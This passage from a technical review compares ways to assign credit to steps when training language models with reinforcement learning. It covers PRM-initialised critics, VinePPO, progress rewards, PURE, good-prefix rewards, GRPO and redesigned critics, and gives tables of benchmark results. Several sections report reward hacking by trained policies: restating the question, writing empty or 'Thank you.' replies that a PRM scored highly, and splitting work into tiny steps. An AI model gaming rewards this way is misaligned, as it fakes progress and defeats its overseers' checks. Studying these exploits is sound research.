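The implicit PRM was also not an ideal critic. Its v is on a log-odds scale because it predicts correctness through the logistic function. For a finished answer with a 90 per cent chance of being right, v should be about 2.2, while the expected reward is 0.9. Subtracting v directly, as the formula does, adds noise. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) also points out that training fits only the score of the whole answer, but the method uses scores for unfinished ones. A PRM trained on labels for individual prefixes would not have this second weakness.

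### When training a PRM in advance made things worse

Cui and colleagues also tested whether training the implicit PRM before reinforcement learning helps. They trained one on 500,000 additional examples generated by Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, and compared it with a PRM that started as a copy of the supervised model. The copy led to much better policies, and the specially trained PRM did worse whether or not it continued to learn during the run.

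They suspect distribution shift, meaning that the PRM had learned from responses unlike those it later had to judge. A PRM that starts as a copy of the supervised model learns only from the current policy's responses. In support, they found that a PRM trained in advance and then frozen told right answers from wrong ones well at first but got steadily worse as the policy changed, while PRMs that kept learning improved. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate it. Training a PRM in advance on the policy's own responses would test it more directly.

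In this experiment the PRM supplied rewards, and its errors do more harm there than in a critic at λ = 1. Dai and colleagues collected their labels from earlier versions of the same model, so distribution shift should be smaller for their PRM than for one trained on other models' responses. Even so, the result shows that extra training on a related task does not guarantee a better starting point.

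### Faster critics, better policies and step labels

The table compares these experiments with the original one. "Final results" means that every prefix of a response has the same label, based on how the response turned out.

| Experiment | Starting critic | Labels | Control | Critic early in training | Final policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikulkov | Reward model trained at every token | Preferences between whole answers | Critic from an ordinary reward model | More accurate | No detectable difference |
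| Shen and colleagues | Pretrained on several policies | Final results | Pretrained on the initial policy, with less data | More accurate, but the gap narrowed | 0.92 points better |
| Yang and colleagues | Taken from an earlier run | Final results | No matched run | More accurate in a rough comparison | Not tested |
| Cui and colleagues | Implicit PRM, with no advance training | Final results | Ordinary PPO critic | Not compared | 0.8 points better, all from AIME |
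| Dai and colleagues | PRM made from an earlier critic | Hard rollout labels for lines | Ordinary PPO critic | Not reported | 10 of 12 scores higher |

The evidence that critics learn faster comes from Nikulkov and from Shen and colleagues, with weaker support from T1. Only Shen and colleagues link a more accurate early critic to a better final policy, and the gain is small and based on one run per condition. Neither finding depends on step labels.

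Step labels could still add something, because they can distinguish between lines of the same program, which a final result can't do. But these experiments also make their benefit harder to prove. A network trained only on whole answers or final results can be an accurate critic from the first step, and its training data take much less work to produce than millions of rollouts. To be worth the extra work, a step-labelled PRM would have to outperform a critic prepared in one of these ways, not just an unprepared one.

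## What else assigns credit to steps, and how does it compare?

A critic is one way to assign credit to the steps of an output. A training run can also sample fresh completions from each step, reward the policy for steps that a PRM scores highly, or give every token in a response the same credit. Other methods keep the critic but change how it predicts. The table compares these options with starting the critic from a PRM.

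| Approach | What it uses to judge a step | Main extra cost | Does it change what training rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic started from a PRM | Labels from earlier rollouts, then new returns | Labelling, training the PRM and running a critic | No |
| Fresh rollouts | New completions by the current policy | Much more sampling | No |
| PRM as a reward | Scores from a trained model, usually frozen | Labelling and training the PRM | Yes |
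| Group average | Nothing, since all steps get the same credit | Several responses per prompt | No, but it can weight prompts differently |
| Redesigned critic | New returns | Up to about twice the computation of PPO | No |

With λ below 1, a critic's errors can still bias the updates, even though the reward stays the same.

### Fresh rollouts in place of a critic

The most direct way to estimate the value of a prefix is to have the current policy finish it several times and average the rewards. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) did this throughout training. A language model can resume from any prefix it is given as input, whereas a robot or a game usually cannot return to the middle of an attempt.

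VinePPO cuts each sampled response into steps and draws K new completions from every step boundary, with K = 9 by default. It then computes

```
V̂(s) = (R_1 + … + R_K) / K
Â    = V̂(after the step) − V̂(before the step)
```

where R_1 to R_K are the rewards of the completions. For the last step, the actual reward replaces the value after the step. Every token in a step gets the same advantage, and PPO updates the policy on the original responses only.

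The estimates are right on average for any number of rollouts K, but they are noisy. With nine rollouts per estimate and a true value of 0.5, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of 0.24. Accuracy rose as Kazemnejad and colleagues increased K from 1 to 3 to 9.

VinePPO's averages are soft rollout labels, so they lack the upward bias of hard labels, and they always describe the current policy. But VinePPO discards each set of rollouts after one round of updates, whereas a PRM can apply what it learned from old labels to new programs.

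Kazemnejad and colleagues tested VinePPO on MATH and GSM8K with DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B. They tuned the settings for PPO and reused them for VinePPO. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO and GRPO with both models on both datasets.

VinePPO's training steps took longer than PPO's, but it needed fewer of them. On MATH, the average step took 583 seconds instead of 312 for the larger model, and 380 instead of 80 for the smaller one. VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer steps and 1.5 times less time for the larger model. For the smaller one, the reported figures are 9 times fewer steps and 3 times less time, although the average step times imply only about 1.9 times less time. VinePPO also avoids the 112 gigabytes of memory that a 7-billion-parameter critic needs for its weights and optimiser.

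These experiments capped responses at 1,024 tokens, and longer responses would need far more computation. A response with n steps needs nK completions, which average about half the length of the response. Together they contain about nK/2 times as many tokens as the response. With K = 9, that is 45 times as many for ten steps and 900 times for 200. A critic produces all its predictions in one pass over the response, so the case for a good critic is strongest when outputs are long.

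### How badly do PPO critics rank steps?

Kazemnejad and colleagues also measured how accurate PPO's critics were. They estimated true values from 256 rollouts per prefix, then sampled five next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic ranked the highest-value step first. Random guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. For most of training the critic did about as well as guessing and improved only slightly, while VinePPO's averages identified the best step with high accuracy.

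Yet the critics' explained variance, measured against the true values, was between 0.7 and 0.9, which would normally suggest a well-trained critic. Both findings can be true because a critic can reach a high explained variance just by recognising which problems are easy.

The critics' errors also grew towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble those in earlier training data, so the critic can rely on memorisation, while later steps vary more. Line labels might help with this weakness. Ranking alternative next lines would therefore be a good test of value initialisation, and more direct than the final pass rate.

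PPO and VinePPO differ in how they use values as well as in how they estimate them, although Kazemnejad and colleagues say that only the estimation differs. PPO worked best with λ = 1, so its critic served only as a baseline. VinePPO uses the change in value across each step, as PPO would with λ = 0. Its success shows what accurate values can do when the algorithm relies on them fully. A critic initialised from a PRM would probably have to be accurate enough for a much lower λ to bring a similar benefit.

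### Rewarding progress under another policy

Several methods reward the policy for steps that a PRM scores highly, as the line reward in Dai and colleagues' experiment does. The policy can then get reward from the PRM's mistakes, and the methods differ mainly in what they reward in order to prevent this.

One option is to set each step's reward to the probability of success after it. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) found in *Rewarding Progress* that this fails when the PRM predicts the success of a much stronger model. That model can solve the problem from almost any prefix, so even restating the question earns a high reward. In their experiments, the policy learned to rephrase the question and never solved it.

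They therefore reward progress, meaning the change in the chance of success from before the step to after it. Restating the question then earns about 0. A second policy, called the prover, defines the chance of success, and a network called a process advantage verifier learns to predict the prover's progress. The policy gradient uses

```
Q^π(s, a) + α · A^μ(s, a)
```

where π is the policy in training, μ is the prover, A^μ is the prover's progress and α sets its weight.

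The prover has to differ from the policy. If they were the same, A^μ would be the policy's own advantage, which the policy gradient already follows, and the extra term would only make the update larger. A PRM that predicted the current policy's success perfectly would therefore be an ideal critic but would add nothing as this kind of reward.

A very strong prover doesn't help either, because it succeeds from good and bad steps alike. Setlur and colleagues recommend a best-of-K policy as a starting point. It samples K responses and keeps the best, so its chance of success is 1 − (1 − v)^K, the same formula as for a hard rollout label. The table shows how much such provers' chances of success differ between two alternative steps.

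| Policy's success rates after the two steps | Difference, K = 1 | Difference, K = 4 | Difference, K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 and 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A large K helps on problems that the policy rarely solves and hurts on the rest. When Setlur and colleagues used progress to choose between partial solutions from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, K = 4 worked better than K = 2 or K = 32. Dai and colleagues' labels can be seen as coming from a best-of-20 prover, so they may be better suited to rewarding progress on hard problems than to initialising a critic.

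The changes in the prover's success rate over a whole response add up to the final result minus its success rate at the prompt. As with potential-based shaping, adding these changes to the reward would not change which policy is best if the algorithm credited each step with all the later changes as well as its own. Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own change, so their extra reward can alter what the policy learns.

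They trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Both models were more than 7 points more accurate than with outcome rewards alone, and the 2-billion-parameter model needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy. Earlier PRMs with automatic labels had improved results by only 1 to 2 per cent. The fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both policies, even though each policy overtook it within a few updates, so a prover evidently does not have to be stronger than the policy or keep up with it.

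### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Cheng and colleagues studied a different exploit, using a PRM trained on human labels of correctness. With ordinary returns, a step gets credit for its own score plus all later scores. In their method, PURE, it gets the lowest score from that step onwards. Steps after the worst one get 0. For a solution with four invented scores, the two rules give

```
PRM scores:              0.9    0.8   −0.6    0.2
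ordinary returns:        1.3    0.4   −0.4    0.2
minimum future score:   −0.6   −0.6   −0.6    0
```

Ordinary returns reward the first two steps of a flawed solution. In Cheng and colleagues' runs, such steps were often general thoughts about approaching the problem, and the policy learned to write those thoughts without solving the problem. Training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from an initial 39.5 to around 30.

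Using the minimum kept training stable for more than 200 steps, and the policy reached a given accuracy on MATH in about 30 per cent of the steps it needed with checked answers alone. But around step 270 the policy began to exploit the PRM by giving empty replies or replies such as "Thank you." The PRM scored these replies highly because it processes text from left to right and has no information about whether more will follow.

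Checking the final answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average score was 53.3 with both kinds of reward and 48.3 with checked answers alone. The paper gives an average of 49.3 for the PRM alone, but the five scores it reports average 48.3, so the PRM may have only tied with checked answers. Of the 5 points gained by combining the rewards, 4.5 come from AMC23, which has only 40 problems. But the combination also scored highest for two other models, beating checked answers alone by 3.8 and 2.7 points, so it probably does help.

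### Using the PRM only to find the first error

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses even less of the PRM's output, keeping only the position of the first error in a wrong response. It takes the first error to be the first step that the PRM scores below 0.8. The policy gets a reward of 0.5 for most of the steps before that error (the "good prefix") and 0 for the rest of the response. The policy can also learn from a problem when every response to it is wrong.

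Of 3,000 wrong responses, 88 per cent contained at least one correct step, and the good prefix made up 34 per cent of the steps on average. Liu and colleagues also tried to show that these prefixes are useful. On 8 of 30 AIME problems, a model failed in all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from its own good prefixes. Extra attempts could explain some of this success, because the model got 32 more for each prefix, or up to 1,024 per problem. A policy with a 0.3 per cent chance of success per attempt has a 9 per cent chance of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts, and a 95 per cent chance in 1,024.

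The training results are stronger evidence. The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO plus the average PRM score | Reward for the good prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 39.8 | 44.8 |

All three models performed worse when trained on the outcome reward plus the PRM's average score than on the outcome reward alone. Dai and colleagues' line reward is similar, but each line receives its own share.

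The policy also learned to exploit the good-prefix reward by splitting its work into many tiny steps, so that more of a wrong response came before the first error. Liu and colleagues reduced this by not rewarding the end of the good prefix. Running the PRM lengthened each training step by only about 10%.

For code, the closest comparison to Dai and colleagues' line reward is PRLCoder, which Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. Its labels need no rollouts, because a second language model rewrites one line of a correct program and tests show whether the changed program still works. This takes little compute, but the policy didn't write the surrounding program, so the label is weak evidence of how likely the policy is to finish its own program correctly. PRLCoder's PRM labelled 76 per cent of held-out examples correctly.

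Ye and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model and tested it on 100 problems from MBPP, with extra test cases.

| Training | Passes in one attempt | At least one pass in 80 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 18.0 | 60.3 |
| Outcome reward model, same training data as the PRM | 20.1 | 57.9 |
| Outcome reward model, trained on preferences | 18.2 | 62.0 |
| PRLCoder | 18.7 | 63.8 |

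Line rewards did best with 80 attempts, but one of the outcome reward models did better with a single attempt. The experiment used few problems and a small model, so it is weak evidence for line rewards in code. PRLCoder's critic started from an ordinary language model, so the experiment does not test value initialisation.

### Why a critic's starting point is harder to exploit

All these methods needed a defence against exploitation, because the reward stays wrong wherever the PRM is wrong. A critic copied from the same PRM can correct the mistakes it inherits. Suppose the PRM scores the reply "Thank you." at 0.9, but the reply fails the final check. If the PRM supplies the reward, the policy receives 0.9 every time it writes this reply. If the PRM only supplies the starting critic, the reward comes from the final check and is 0.

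At λ = 1, the token that ends the reply then has an advantage of 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. At λ = 0, the words "Thank you." first get a false bonus of 0.4, so the policy might briefly write them more often. But each of these replies also trains the critic to predict a value of 0, so the bonus disappears. This makes value initialisation safer, but it also reduces the PRM's influence on the policy.

### Giving every step the same credit

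Group-relative methods do without both a critic and a PRM. GRPO samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and gives every token in response i the advantage

```
Â_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)
```

If two of eight responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token in a correct response gets an advantage of +1.73, and every token in a wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the advantages are 0 and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

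GRPO uses the group's mean reward, which estimates the value of the prompt, as the baseline for every later prefix too. Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that this mean includes the response's own reward, which biases the gradient. A related method, RLOO, uses the mean of the other responses instead. The difference is small, because subtracting the full mean from a response's reward gives RLOO's advantage multiplied by (G − 1)/G, where G is the number of responses, or 7/8 for eight responses. GRPO's division by the standard deviation matters more. In a group of eight, a single correct response gets an advantage of +2.65, while each of four correct responses gets only +1, so GRPO puts extra weight on rare successes.

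GRPO often does as well as PPO with a trained critic, which seriously challenges the case for fine-grained credit assignment. In Shan and colleagues' experiments, for example, GRPO averaged 50.2 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, and VC-PPO, which uses a pretrained critic, averaged 50.4 per cent. If dividing credit between steps were important, we would expect the critic to give PPO a clear lead.

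One possible explanation is that step-level credit matters little, since a large training run can average out the noise of a single score per response. Another is that ordinary critics are too inaccurate to provide the benefit. VinePPO beat GRPO using accurate values, which supports the second explanation, at least for short mathematics solutions. Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most steps hardly change the chance of success. GRPO still raises or lowers the probability of the tokens in all those steps, which adds noise without improving the policy.

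DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, and Cheng and colleagues note that its developers listed PRMs among their unsuccessful attempts. The developers gave three reasons:

- it is hard to define a step in general reasoning;
- it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale;
- a learned PRM leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more resources and complicates the training process.

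They still considered PRMs useful for choosing among finished answers. Their objections apply only partly to value initialisation for code. Each line of code can serve as a step, and unit tests can check completions automatically, if imperfectly. Reward hacking is much less of a problem if the PRM only supplies the critic's starting weights. Value initialisation still requires more computation than GRPO, because it needs both a PRM and a critic and GRPO needs neither.

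### A critic that reasons before it answers

If ordinary critics are too inaccurate, better initialisation or a different design might help. Shan and colleagues blame the critics' single-pass design. They cite theoretical results showing that some value functions need more sequential computation than one pass through any network of practical size allows. Those results concern specially constructed problems, so they show only that such a limit is possible for real problems.

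Their alternative, called GenAC, is a language model that writes out its reasoning and then gives the policy's chance of success as a whole number from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent success rate. It first imitates reasoning written by GPT-5. Then the policy stays frozen while the critic trains by reinforcement learning on the reward

```
1 − (r − v̂)²
```

where r is the actual result, 1 or 0, and v̂ is the prediction divided by 10. After that, the critic and the policy train together.

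Shan and colleagues tested how often each kind of critic could pick the best of several next steps. Their test is similar to VinePPO's ranking test.

| Number of alternatives | Guessing | Ordinary critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The generative critic was clearly better, but it still failed to identify the best of eight steps two times out of three. Its squared error was 20 per cent lower than the ordinary critic's on problems like those in training, and about 50 per cent lower on unfamiliar problems from AIME and a set of science questions.

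With Qwen3-8B-Base as the policy, GenAC averaged 51.9 per cent on the six benchmarks, compared with 50.4 for VC-PPO. Almost nine-tenths of the gain came from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which together have 70 problems. However, when Shan and colleagues repeated the runs with different seeds, GenAC stayed clearly ahead, while GRPO and VC-PPO remained about level. Few of the other comparisons are supported by repeated runs. GenAC needs about 2.1 times as much computation per iteration as PPO.

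In the same study, GPT-5 predicted the policy's chances of success poorly, with a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the fully trained critic. It could assess the mathematics but had no information about how capable this particular policy was. A PRM trained on another policy's rollouts has a similar problem. Shan and colleagues report that starting the critic by imitating GPT-5 mainly kept its reasoning to a stable length, and that training on actual results was enough to make it accurate.

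### A critic that predicts a distribution

*Start Classifying* (2026) describes a change that requires fewer resources. The critic divides the range of possible values into 101 narrow bins and assigns a probability to each, as a classifier would, instead of outputting one number. The training target is a smooth bump of probability centred on the observed return. PPO then uses the probability-weighted average of the bins as the value.

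All the PPO runs in the comparison started from the same weights, used critic pretraining and updated the policy in the same way. The table gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, over 256 attempts per problem. DAPO is a variant of GRPO.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| DAPO, no critic | 16.0 |
| PPO, squared error | 15.9 |
| PPO, two categories (success or failure) | 15.5 |
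| PPO, all the target in the nearest bin | 14.9 |
| PPO, target split between the two nearest bins | 17.6 |
| PPO, smooth target | 18.7 |

The smooth target also raised the average from 15.3 to 17.2 for a second model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The critic's predictions matched actual success rates more closely, and its advantage estimates were less noisy. With squared error, the critic had been overconfident about prefixes likely to fail.

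This would be a large effect, since λ was 1 and the critic served only as a baseline. Both Nikulkov and Cui et al. found little or no benefit from changing the critic at that setting. Chance may also explain part of the effect. With λ = 1, every return is 1 or 0, so putting the target in the nearest bin should give almost the same training signal as splitting it between the nearest two. Yet the policies trained in these two ways differ by 2.7 points, nearly as much as the 2.9 points between the smooth target and squared error. Repeated runs would show how much of either gap is due to chance.

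### Is the starting point the bottleneck?

Both redesigns improved on ordinary critics that had already had value pretraining. In *Start Classifying*, the starting weights were also identical, so they cannot explain the difference. These results suggest that a critic's design and loss limit it more than its starting weights do.

The ordinary critics in these studies were also limited by learning only from final results. A single-pass network can tell steps apart when it is trained on labels that distinguish them. The PRM in Liu and colleagues' method is such a network, and it located errors well enough to improve the policy. Some of the weakness that seems to come from the critics' design may therefore come from a lack of step-level information, which a PRM could supply.

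An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by starting ordinary and generative critics from both a base model and a PRM, training them all on the same returns, and testing how well each ranks alternative next steps. If the ordinary critic that started from a PRM kept its lead over the one that started from a base model, missing information would be the main problem. If that lead disappeared while the generative critics stayed ahead of the ordinary ones, the main problem would be the ordinary critic's design.
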